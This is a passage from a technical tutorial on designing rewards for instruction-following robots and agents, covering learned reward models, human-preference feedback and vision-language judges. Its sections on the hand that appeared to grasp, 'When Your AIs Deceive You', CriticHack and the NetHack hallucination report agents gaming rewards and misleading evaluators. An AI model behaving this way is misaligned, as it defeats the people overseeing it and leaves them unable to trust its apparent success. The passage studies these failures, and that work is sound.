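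New names for objects, such as "range" for "stove", lowered success the most, by 20 to 51 points depending on the policy. Kim and colleagues suggest that a tabletop robot can often guess the verb because it has only a few possible movements and each object suits only some of them, while the names of objects are open-ended.

Kim and colleagues used dynamic time warping to produce the last column. They averaged the successful paths for each task and counted a failure as a planning error if it was further from that average than any success. By this measure, most failures were planning errors, in which the arm headed somewhere else rather than fumbling the right task. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) later found success rates between 51% and 82% on the same paraphrases, and the models most robust to visual changes were not the most robust to rewording.

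Yin and Zhang found that the failing policies often still contained the right information. When they replaced VLA-Adapter's internal features for a paraphrase with those for the original command, success in matched episodes rose from 60% to 96%. They then added a frozen text encoder that processes the command separately from the image, hid the command from the original vision-language network, and retrained the part that produces actions. Success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 70.9% without any paraphrases in training, and stayed at 98% on the original commands. π0.5, which already handled paraphrases better, gained only two points. Some inconsistency therefore comes from how the network represents sentences, and the designer can reduce it without changing the reward. A better encoder would probably not be enough for RoboFollow's policies, which had learned sentences as labels for memorised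 movements.

### When context should change the interpretation

Some of LIBERO-Para's paraphrases arguably don't mean the same thing as the original command. It counts "Is the stove heating up?" and "The stove is still off" as commands to turn on the stove, but a person who asks the question may only want an answer. Success fell to around 48% on such indirect wordings. "Carefully turn on the stove" adds a requirement about how to move, so a reward that treats it as equivalent to "turn on the stove" teaches the robot to ignore "carefully".

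The same sentence can also call for different behaviour in different scenes. *Microplanning with Communicative Intentions* gives the example "Remove the rabbit from the hat", said in a scene with several rabbits and several hats. The verb identifies the right rabbit, because only one of them is in a hat. In another example, "Hold the cup under the spigot" doesn't specify which way up the cup should be until the speaker adds "to fill it with coffee".

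The meaning of a command also depends on what the speaker could have said instead. *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (2017) found that agents followed instructions better when they reasoned about the speaker's choice of words. Suppose a red cup, a red bowl and a blue bowl are on the table, and someone asks for "the red one". Someone who wanted the cup could have said "the cup", so the speaker probably wants the red bowl. If the red bowl were not there, the same words would mean the cup. *Situated Instruction Following* (2024) extends this to what the speaker has been doing and is likely to do next. For example, "Bring me my cup" may mean the blue cup if the speaker has just poured coffee into it.

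The designer therefore has to define equivalence for each scene. Two commands are equivalent if the speaker would accept exactly the same episodes under both. "Put the cup on the shelf" and "put the red cup on the shelf" are equivalent if the red cup is the only cup. If there is also a blue cup, the first command is ambiguous, and rewarding the robot for treating the two commands alike would teach it to assume that "the cup" means the red one. In a simulator, the designer can generate paraphrases after placing the objects and discard any that don't identify the same target. If a command is still ambiguous, neither half of the consistency score applies, and the robot should earn more reward for asking which cup the person means than for guessing.

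## Learning the reward from examples and human judgements

A hand-written reward needs a program that can interpret every command the agent might receive. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with the command "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can stand anywhere and face any direction, and the positions of any blue blocks don't matter. In the paper's 5-by-5 grid world, 36 building instructions of this kind have about 390 million correct final states. People can recognise a correct result much more easily than they can define one, so a designer can collect examples or judgements and train a network, the *reward model*, to score behaviour against the command.

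### AGILE: learning from finished states

Their method, AGILE, trains a reward model and a policy together. Its data are instructions paired with finished states, such as "put a red circle north of a blue square" with an image of that arrangement, so nobody has to demonstrate the movements. Training repeats three steps:

1. The policy acts on an instruction for up to 30 steps, and the program stores each state in a buffer along with the instruction.
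2. The reward model trains on equal numbers of example pairs, labelled 1, and pairs from the buffer, labelled 0. Researchers call a network that learns to tell two sources apart a *discriminator*.
3. The policy receives a reward of 1 on every step where the discriminator's output is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy.

Let $D_\phi(c,s)$ be the discriminator's probability that state *s* fulfils instruction *c*, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of examples and $\mathcal{B}$ the buffer. The reward model minimises

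$$L_D(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(c,s)\sim\mathcal{B}}\left[-\log\big(1 - D_\phi(c,s)\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(c,g)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log D_\phi(c,g)\right]$$

and the policy maximises

$$R_\pi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\,\hat r_t\right] + \alpha H(\pi_\theta), \qquad \hat r_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D_\phi(c,s_t) > 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha H(\pi_\theta)$ is a small bonus for varied actions.

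In the main test, the agent had to follow 990 instructions about spatial relations between blocks. Bahdanau and colleagues arbitrarily defined "north of" as the cell immediately above, and the reward model had to infer this from examples. AGILE reached 99.5% success. An agent with the true reward learned more slowly than AGILE, but reached 99.9% with reward prediction as an auxiliary objective. The reward model's false positive rate was 20% to 50% during the first 20 million steps, which gave the untrained policy some reward to learn from and may explain AGILE's faster start.

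In most of these experiments, the networks' structure mirrored the parsed instruction, so the designers still needed to know the grammar. A version that processed the instruction as a plain sequence of symbols reached 97.5%, which is better evidence that the method could work with ordinary language. Success was equally high on instructions held out of training.

The building instructions were harder. The researchers wrote no reward function for them and judged 200 final states by eye. The agent built the right shape in 92% of episodes with four blocks but only 24% of those with eight, where blocks of the other colour got in its way.

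### When successes count as failures

AGILE labels everything the agent does as a failure. This is nearly always correct at first, but less often as the agent improves. Suppose the example photographs show the red cup on the left half of the shelf as often as on the right. The agent has learned to put the cup on the left, and 60% of the states in its buffer show it there. The discriminator minimises its loss by scoring each kind of state as its share of the examples divided by the sum of its shares of the examples and the buffer. A cup on the left scores 0.5/(0.5 + 0.6) = 0.45, so a correct placement gets no reward. A cup on the right would score 1 because the buffer has no such states, so training pushes the agent to the right until the buffer fills with those states too. Placing the cup on each side equally often would only delay the problem, because the score for a correct state approaches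 0.5 as failures disappear from the buffer.

Bahdanau and colleagues rank the states from the buffer by the discriminator's score, discard the highest-scoring ones because they are probably successes, and train the discriminator on the rest. Keeping only the lowest-scoring 25% worked best. When they kept more, learning was faster at first, but performance began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps.

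In the kitchen, if the successes score highest, discarding the top 75% of the buffer would remove all of them, since they make up 60% of it. It would also remove the failures that look most like successes, such as a cup balanced on the edge of the shelf, which the reward model needs in order to learn to tell the two apart. The right percentage depends on the task, so the designer needs an independent measure of success to choose it.

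Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much the wrong labels harm training. They worked in BabyAI with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the method that inspired AGILE, and trained the discriminator on whole episodes. They used the environment's true reward to remove the agent's successes from the discriminator's negative examples, which they call *oracle filtering*. This is a diagnostic tool rather than a practical solution, since a designer who had the true reward wouldn't need to learn one.

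Their practical solution, *fake conditioning*, pairs each of the agent's episodes with an instruction other than the one it was following. If the agent went to the yellow key, the episode is a failure for "go to the red ball", however skilled the agent is. They combined this with a second discriminator that learned to distinguish finished demonstrations from unfinished ones.

| Success rate | Go to an object, 2,000 demonstrations | Go to an object, 125,000 | Put one object next to another, 3,900 | Put one object next to another, 250,000 |
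|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 67.3% | 99.9% | 26.8% | 99.9% |
| GAIL | 52.3% | 98.7% | 26.9% | 94.9% |
| GAIL with oracle filtering | 99.5% | 99.7% | 66.7% | 97.4% |
| GAIL with fake conditioning and completion detector | 98.9% | 99.8% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

Wrong labels evidently caused most of GAIL's failures on the easier task. On the harder task, fake conditioning did much better than oracle filtering when demonstrations were scarce, perhaps because swapped instructions also force the reward model to use the words of the instruction.

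For the kitchen, the designer should draw the swapped instruction from the other commands that were possible in the same scene and that the episode did not fulfil. If the swapped instruction names an object that isn't in the scene, the discriminator can detect the mismatch from the scene alone. If it is too general, such as "put a cup on the shelf" in place of "put the red cup on the shelf", the episode may still fulfil it.

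*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) offers another remedy, which is to treat the agent's experience as unlabelled data containing both successes and failures.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be the best thing to do. *From Language to Goals* applied a version of this to commands such as "move the pan to the living room" in simulated houses. The method assumes that a demonstrator is exponentially more likely to take a path with a higher total reward. Its update to the reward network is

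$$\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho^{\text{demo}}(s,a) - \rho^{*}(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(o(s), a, c)$$

where $\rho^{\text{demo}}$ is how often the demonstrator takes action *a* in state *s*, $\rho^{*}$ is how often the best policy under the current reward does so, and $o(s)$ is what the agent sees. If every demonstration ends in the living room but the current best policy ends there only 60% of the time and in the kitchen otherwise, the update raises the reward in the living room and lowers it in the kitchen. It stops once the two patterns match.

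The experiment used 1,413 tasks in 76 houses, with ten demonstrations per task. These are the success rates:

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the best policy | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| AGILE | 18.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| GAIL with exact planning | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Reward network trained on the true rewards | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

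The comparison with AGILE is unfair, because AGILE had to learn by trial and error while the inverse method used a planner that knew the layout of each house. GAIL with the same planner is a better comparison. It did as well as the inverse method in training but eight points worse in new houses, which supports the argument that a discriminator's output can't be reused as a reward elsewhere.

The 36.4% also depends on exact planning in the new houses. When an agent learned there by trial and error from the same reward, it succeeded only 8.0% of the time, about as often as the imitation policy. Exploration was a large part of the problem, since even the network trained on true rewards fell to 9.2%. Adding an ideal shaping reward raised that network's success to 57.5%, but the inverse method's only to 14.9%. Rewards inferred from demonstrations contained small random variations, which can mislead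 an agent that hasn't yet found the large reward at the goal.

A common error was to reward the agent for reaching the destination while still holding the object, the same mistake as rewarding a cup held in front of the shelf. Training also required a complete map of each house, and every pixel in the agent's images already had an object label.

Later work has relaxed some of these requirements. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2020) used an adversarial version of the method on Room-to-Room's photographed buildings and generated new descriptions of existing paths to vary the training data. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a large language model to identify which parts of the state matter for an instruction and to clarify ambiguous instructions.

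### Turning comparisons into a reward

Some behaviour is easy to judge but hard to demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by showing a person pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which was better. The reward model has to predict the answers. If $\hat R(\sigma)$ is the sum of its rewards over clip σ, the *Bradley-Terry* formula gives the probability that the person prefers the first clip:

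$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)}$$

If the first clip's total is 2 and the second's is 1, the predicted probability that the person picks the first is 73%. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice, so if the person picks the second clip, training narrows the gap or reverses it. The researchers also assumed that 10% of answers were random. With this assumption, carelessly picking the clip with the lower total in a pair with a gap of 10 adds 3 to the loss instead of 10.

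The formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards, so adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the predictions for clips of equal length. But if an agent can end an episode early, a positive constant encourages it to delay and a negative one encourages it to stop at once, as with the language models that walked into the water. Christiano and colleagues made all episodes the same length and normalised the rewards.

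With 700 comparisons per task, their agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari games were more mixed. Each reward model covered a single task. For an agent that follows commands, $\hat R$ would also need the command as input, and the person comparing behaviors would need to see the command.

People also had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* explains that the agent reaches situations nobody has judged, where the reward model may predict too high a reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern more generally.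 Optimising a wrongly learned reward led to high predicted reward and low true reward. Models were more likely to learn the wrong reward when irrelevant features happened to accompany preferred behaviour or when answers were noisy.

Asking only which clip is better can also be ambiguous. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to move toast to a plate with a spatula. One attempt might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. The researchers therefore let annotators name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and compare the attempts on each one. The reward model takes the name of the criterion as input, and the policy receives the scores on all of them.

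On four real tasks, this did 38 percentage points better than the next best method, with 20 trials per method on each task. In a simulated task of placing two objects in order, its advantage over an equal number of overall comparisons was much smaller (84% against 79%) and within the margin of error. Named criteria probably help most when the manner of doing a task matters, as in the command "carefully put the cup on the shelf".

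### Marking progress in a playroom

Comparing two attempts is difficult when people give free-form commands, because the attempts may involve different rooms, objects and requests. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) instead had people compare moments within one episode. Annotators watched recordings of agents following spoken-style instructions and answering questions in a simulated 3D playroom, and marked each point where the agent made progress or a mistake. For "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", they would mark picking up the duck as positive and entering the wrong room as negative.

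The reward model gives each moment a utility *U*, based on everything seen and said so far. A positive mark between times $t_1$ and $t_2$ counts as a preference for the later moment, with a Bradley-Terry probability of

$$\sigma\big(U(x_{\le t_2}) - U(x_{\le t_1})\big)$$

where σ is now the logistic function. The reward at each step is the gain in utility, $U(x_{\le t+1}) - U(x_{\le t})$. As with the reward for distance gained, discounting leaves a small profit in loops such as picking up the duck and dropping it again. To teach the reward model to use the instruction, the researchers also created artificial failures by swapping instructions between episodes, much as in fake conditioning.

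The agent first learned by imitation, then continued to train on human demonstrations together with the learned reward. In live five-minute sessions, people judged 89% of its interactions successful. This was 93% of the success rate for human players and significantly better than imitation alone. On "put X next to Y" tasks, reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate.

They also trained agents with hand-written rewards for six simple tasks. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on 162 scenarios taken from real interactions with people. This is good evidence for learning the reward when commands are open-ended, although the six tasks also covered a much narrower range of training situations.

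Annotators can judge immediate progress more easily than long-term consequences. If they mark it as a mistake when the agent moves a box away from the shelf, the agent may learn not to move the box even when it is blocking the way. The researchers tried repeating the cycle of recording, marking and training on one task, building towers. This helped, and after the second round the agent scored higher than people did.

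### The hand that appeared to grasp

Human judgements can also be wrong when the camera view is misleading. The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp a ball earned its reward because the evaluators couldn't judge depth from the video. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

More comparisons from the same camera would not have helped, because they would only have made the reward model better at predicting the evaluator's mistaken judgement. Suppose an evaluator who sees the hand covering the object thinks there is an 80% chance that the hand is holding it. A robot that tries to grasp the object succeeds 60% of the time and visibly drops it otherwise, so its average judged value is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A robot that hovers its hand in front of the object always gets 0.8.

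*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that what the evaluator observes is a fixed function of the true state, and that evaluators compare episodes by the reward they believe each one earned. Even with unlimited comparisons, the policy that this feedback favours may not be the best one. If it isn't, that policy must make evaluators overestimate its performance more than the best policy would, or sacrifice some real reward to look better, or both. A kitchen robot that held every cup up to the camera before shelving it would have the second fault. Modelling what evaluators can't see helped in small experiments, but it requires knowing what they believe about the hidden parts of the scene, so adding a second camera is usually easier.

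### What the data cost

| Data | Amount used | Where it tends to err |
|---|---|---|
| Finished states, Bahdanau and colleagues | 8,000 for 60% success, about 130,000 for the best result | Rejects correct states as the agent improves; can't judge how the agent got there |
| Demonstrations, Żołna and colleagues | 2,000 to 5,500 per type of task for 96% to 99% success | May reward imitating the demonstrator's habits |
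| Overall comparisons, Christiano and colleagues | 700 to 5,500 per task, at 3 to 5 seconds each | Unreliable for behaviour that nobody has judged |
| Comparisons on named criteria, Torne and colleagues | 295 pairs with 1,477 judgements for the toast task | Omits criteria that nobody thought to name |
| Marks of progress, Abramson and colleagues | 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes | Undervalues steps that only help later |

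Programs generated the finished states in the first row, so they took almost no human time. If a person arranged and photographed each one in 30 seconds, 130,000 of them would take about 1,080 hours, while 700 comparisons take less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. Judging each pair of videos on several criteria at once is also about 50% faster per judgement, because the annotator watches the pair only once.

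The playroom recordings total about 30,000 hours, but the resulting reward model covered whatever people chose to ask for. Having people mark progress is therefore worthwhile when the commands are too varied to list. For a few fixed commands, comparisons or examples of finished states are a better starting point.

Training a physical robot takes human work besides judging its attempts. When Amin and colleagues trained their espresso robot, people also had to reset the scene between attempts.

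## Using pretrained models as judges

A model trained on pictures and text from the web has already learned roughly what a red cup on a shelf looks like, so it may be able to judge a robot without thousands of new examples. A designer can measure how closely the robot's behaviour matches the command, ask a general model whether the robot has carried it out, or train a model specifically to score robot videos. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) reviews 114 methods that use pretrained models in these and related ways.

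### Similarity between behaviour and command

Similarity rewards use a model such as CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and CLIP's training gave matching pictures and captions similar embeddings. If *u* is the embedding of the agent's recent behaviour and *v* is the embedding of the instruction, the reward is their cosine similarity:

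$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u^{\top} v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

This is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It needs no robot data and is fast enough to compute at every step.

The weakness is that similar sentences can have similar embeddings even when they ask for different things. "Put the red cup on the shelf" and "put the blue cup on the shelf" share six of their seven words, so a video of the wrong cup may score almost as well as a video of the right one. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this with CLIP and a video version, X-CLIP, after fine-tuning them on expert play. They took matching pairs of behaviour and instruction, then reversed the behaviour, put "do not" in front of the instruction, swapped the order of two tasks, or cut one of the two tasks. None of the altered pairs fulfils its instruction,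 but the models still gave them high scores.

In Montezuma's Revenge, Crafter (a two-dimensional survival game) and a BabyAI grid world, agents trained on these scores did worse than agents with a curiosity bonus, and even worse than agents with only the game's own reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the similarity model rewarded the character for falling off cliffs.

### Why false positives do more harm

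Huang and colleagues first explain why rewards for subtasks should help. An agent that has never succeeded searches more or less at random, and a random walk takes time proportional to *D*² to cover a distance *D*. Splitting the distance into *n* equal parts, each with its own reward, reduces this to *n*(*D*/*n*)² = *D*²/*n*. Five subtasks could therefore make the search up to five times faster, if the rewards mark real progress.

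They then treat the reward as an estimate, *h*(*s*), of how much reward the agent can still earn from state *s*. If success earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, a state 10 steps from the goal is worth 0.90 and a state 50 steps away is worth 0.61. Suppose the model wrongly credits the robot with finishing a subtask. The estimate is then 0.90, but the robot is actually 50 steps away because it has to go back and redo the subtask. If the estimates for the neighbouring states are correct, every move appears to lose value, so the policy has an incentive to stay. A false negative makes the estimate too low, which removes some guidance but doesn't give the agent an incentive to stop there.

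Their theorem expresses this as a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. Underestimates leave part of that limit unchanged, while a single overestimate can raise it. This shows that false positives can do more damage, but not that they always will.

In an experiment with artificial errors, false positives also lowered the final score more than false negatives did. One reward model missed a certain percentage of the correct subgoals, and the other gave an extra reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of locations on the map. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a map has many more locations than subgoals.

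### A stricter similarity reward

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI, pays for an instruction only once, and only if the similarity is high:

$$r = \max\left(\mathbf{1}\left[p(c \mid \tau) \ge \hat{q}\right] - p(c),\; 0\right)$$

Here $p(c \mid \tau)$ is the similarity between instruction $c$ and the agent's recent path $\tau$, $\hat{q}$ is a threshold, and $p(c)$ is the share of steps on which the previous version of the policy passed that threshold. If "climb the ladder" passed on 2% of steps, passing it now earns 0.98, while passing an instruction that passed on 60% of steps earns 0.40. The subtraction comes from *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. An instruction that passes on almost every step gives little information about what the agent did.

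Huang and colleagues set the threshold from correct pairs, so that it accepts a chosen share of them, such as 90%. This controls how many successes the reward misses, but it doesn't guarantee that failures score lower, so a reversed video that scores as well as a real success still passes.

These are the scores for the similarity model that uses single frames. Every agent also received the game's own reward.

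| Additional reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Grid world | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity and curiosity | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BiMI and curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI tripled the score in the grid world and, together with curiosity, nearly doubled it in Montezuma's Revenge. The gains over curiosity alone were much smaller, and BiMI with curiosity was clearly better only in Montezuma's Revenge. In the grid world the two were about equal, and in Crafter every agent with a similarity reward did worse than the agent with no additional reward. One possible reason is that BiMI also gives less reward for things the agent does often and correctly. A designer should therefore try a curiosity bonus first and keep the similarity reward only if it improves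 on curiosity alone.

### Asking a general model

A VLM can judge from a video whether a robot put the red cup on the shelf, so the designer only has to write the question. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) tested this on a simulated task in which an arm has to pick up a nut and fit it in place. Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, judged each attempt as a success or a failure. Across five training runs, the reward from the VLM rose while the real success rate stayed at zero.

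The VLM often labeled the task successful too early, for example as soon as the arm picked up the nut. This is the same error as rewarding a cup held in front of the shelf, but it came from the VLM's judgment rather than a faulty height test.

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the question before training starts. A person records a few demonstrations and marks where each one succeeds. Cutting each recording off at every time step turns it into many clips, most of which end before the task is finished. A second VLM sees the current instruction and some of the clips that the judge got wrong, and proposes a new instruction. The program keeps the new wording if it increases

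$$\text{TNR} + 0.01\,\text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. On a task of moving a can, the original instruction accepted all of the finished clips but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones. The new instruction accepted 68.8% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones.

Because TPR has a small weight, the score penalizes false positives heavily, but it also gives a judge that always answers "no" 1.00, barely less than the new instruction's 1.007. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovered once it reached an instruction that made the judge always answer "no", so they ran it ten times and kept the best result.

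The new instructions improved success by up to 40% on four simulated tasks. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy did about as well as one trained with a hand-written check. These results are good evidence that wording matters, but the 0% false positive rate comes from the same demonstrations that guided the search. The unfinished clips were all beginnings of successful attempts, so none showed the robot finishing the task with the wrong object, which is the error that matters most for following commands.

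Some of the new instructions also described the scene incorrectly. One called a blue stick red, apparently because of how the stick looked next to the gripper, yet the judge became more accurate. The error is harmless if the robot only ever handles one stick, but if another command in the same scene named a red stick, the two rewards could easily be confused. Paraphrasing a command can also change the VLM's verdict, so a designer with many commands would have to check each new wording separately.

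### Requiring more confidence

A simpler way to make a VLM stricter is to use the probability that it gives to the word "yes". Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, needed a judge for attempts that a video model had imagined, because they wanted to train a robot policy on the successful ones. They fine-tuned a small VLM on real attempts and compared its direct yes-or-no answers with human labels for 40 attempts:

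| | VLM said success | VLM said failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 15 | 7 |
| Real failure | 8 | 10 |

The VLM accepted 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of the attempts it accepted were failures. This share is higher when the policy is weaker. On a circle-drawing task, the starting policy succeeded only 22% of the time, so with the same error rates, about 70% of the accepted attempts would be failures.

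Guo and colleagues therefore accepted an attempt only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives. A stricter threshold also rejects more true successes, but this mattered little because they could generate 500 imagined attempts per task. It would matter more in reinforcement learning on a real robot arm, where early successes may be rare.

Average success over five real tasks rose from 46.0% to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% for a policy trained only on its successful real attempts. The imagined attempts therefore helped, but the experiments did not compare different thresholds, so it isn't clear how much the threshold of 0.8 contributed.

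### Turning successes into failures

A dedicated reward model learns from robot videos what success and failure look like. Most public recordings are successful demonstrations, so the first problem is finding enough failures. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates failure examples from successful ones in two ways.

The first keeps the video and changes the command. If the robot put a pepper in a pot, the video is a failure for "clean the pot on the stove" and a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf". One language model describes the video and plans new commands, a second writes them, and the first checks the results. The second way keeps the command and cuts the video off early. Each example gets a score from 1 to 5:

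| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant change |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

Lee and colleagues chose this scale after an experiment in simulation, where policies improved faster with a learned progress score than with a learned judgment of success or failure. They then trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 45,000 scored episodes and compared them with 20 other VLMs on a benchmark of 2,831 episodes whose scores a person had checked. The table gives the average distance from the correct score for some of the models, so lower is better. The last column covers only RoboArena, a set of 1,000 real attempts scored by people.

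| Model | Rank of 22 | All episodes | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 1 | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before robot training | 7 | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The overall ranking probably overstates how well two of these models perform. Many of the test failures were made by the same process as RoboReward's training failures. GPT-5 mini planned and checked those examples, so any that it would have scored differently were less likely to reach the benchmark. On RoboArena, robot training improved the 8B model by 0.08 instead of 0.23. Training on the manufactured failures made little difference there for the 4B model, which scored 0.797 without them and 0.806 with them. They helped much more on the rest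 of the benchmark, since removing them raised the overall error from 0.845 to 1.450.

The average error also counts scores that are too high the same as scores that are too low. Giving a failed attempt 5 instead of 4 adds as much error as giving a success 4 instead of 5, although the first mistake is worse for training. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed, and another 5 to an attempt in which the arm was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged.

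Lee and colleagues then trained a real arm on two tasks with different judges, testing each policy 20 times:

| Source of reward | Put the monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward was clearly useful on this arm, but policies trained with it failed to reach meaningful success rates in Gumbsch and colleagues' simulated tasks, perhaps because RoboReward had learned from videos of real robots.

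### Learning from comparisons between attempts

Scoring every moment of a failed attempt is difficult, because a robot may pick up a cup, drop it and pick it up again. It is much easier to say that a failed attempt was worse than a successful one. In *Robometer* (2026), Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used such comparisons to train on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including failures that nobody had scored. The training loss has three parts:

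$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}}$$

For a successful demonstration with *T* frames, the correct progress at frame *t* is *t*/*T*, and only the last frame counts as a success. For the preference loss, the model sees two videos and one instruction and predicts which video fulfils the instruction better. The pairs come from three sources:

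- two attempts at the same command, one better than the other;
- two videos of different tasks, where the one that doesn't match the command also gets a progress of 0;
- a demonstration and a copy that runs partly backwards, so that its progress has to fall.

A separate output makes the comparison, while the policy is trained on the progress score, so comparisons work partly like an auxiliary objective. The table shows how adding comparisons affected results on new robots and scenes. Kendall's τ measures how well the model ranks failed, mediocre and successful attempts, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the correct order.

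| Training | Progress rises with time in successful videos | Kendall's τ | Average score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column hardly changes, so a model can follow successful videos almost perfectly and still be poor at recognising failures. RoboReward's 4B model had a τ of 0.50 in the same test. *Robometer*'s method reached 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data, so more of Robometer's advantage came from its larger dataset than from its method.

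The difference was larger when the models were used to train a real arm. The success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes with *Robometer*, but only to 55% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object, and that score also ended the episode. A judge that is used to end episodes has many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly reports success on 2% of checks, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 50 checks is 64%.

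If the agent receives a progress score at every step, the designer should use the score as the potential in potential-based reward shaping. Otherwise, a robot told to put a cup on a shelf could keep collecting reward by holding the cup in front of the shelf.

### Newer judges

The general models in RoboReward's ranking are no longer current, and better prompts may have reduced the advantage of specialized training. *D&A* (2026) has a VLM describe a video before assessing it, with no training on robot data. On its own benchmark of 54 attempts, it had a Kendall's τ of 0.67, against 0.56 for *Robometer* and 0.43 for RoboReward. But each of these three judges comes first on the benchmark its developers built, so the rankings don't show which is best. *RoboJev* (2026) is another open judge, trained to detect success, but its developers haven't yet used it to train a policy.

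Liang, Lin and colleagues' survey includes a broader comparison of 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores were good enough to choose between whole attempts or filter out bad ones. Scores during an attempt were less reliable because they tracked elapsed time more closely than the robot's progress. Labels such as *t*/*T* may encourage this, since they rise at every frame whatever the robot is doing. None of the judges gave a signal when the video didn't show the part of the scene that decided the outcome. The survey also cites CriticHack, in which training against a fixed reward model increased both successes and wrong-object failures.

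### How two reasonable rewards produced a hallucination

A judge's score is often added to a reward for the task itself, and the combination can fail even when each part seems reasonable. The NetHack agent that ate a yellow mold and hallucinated the Oracle had a reward of this kind. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, took short messages that the game displays, such as "The door opens.", and asked the language model Llama 2 which of two messages was the better sign. They trained a reward model $r_\phi$ on the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula. The agent then received

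$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} r_\phi(m)/N(m)^{\beta} & \text{if } r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $N(m)$ is how often message *m* has appeared in the episode. The division discourages the agent from repeating one event. With β = 1, opening a door 100 times earns about five times as much as opening it once.

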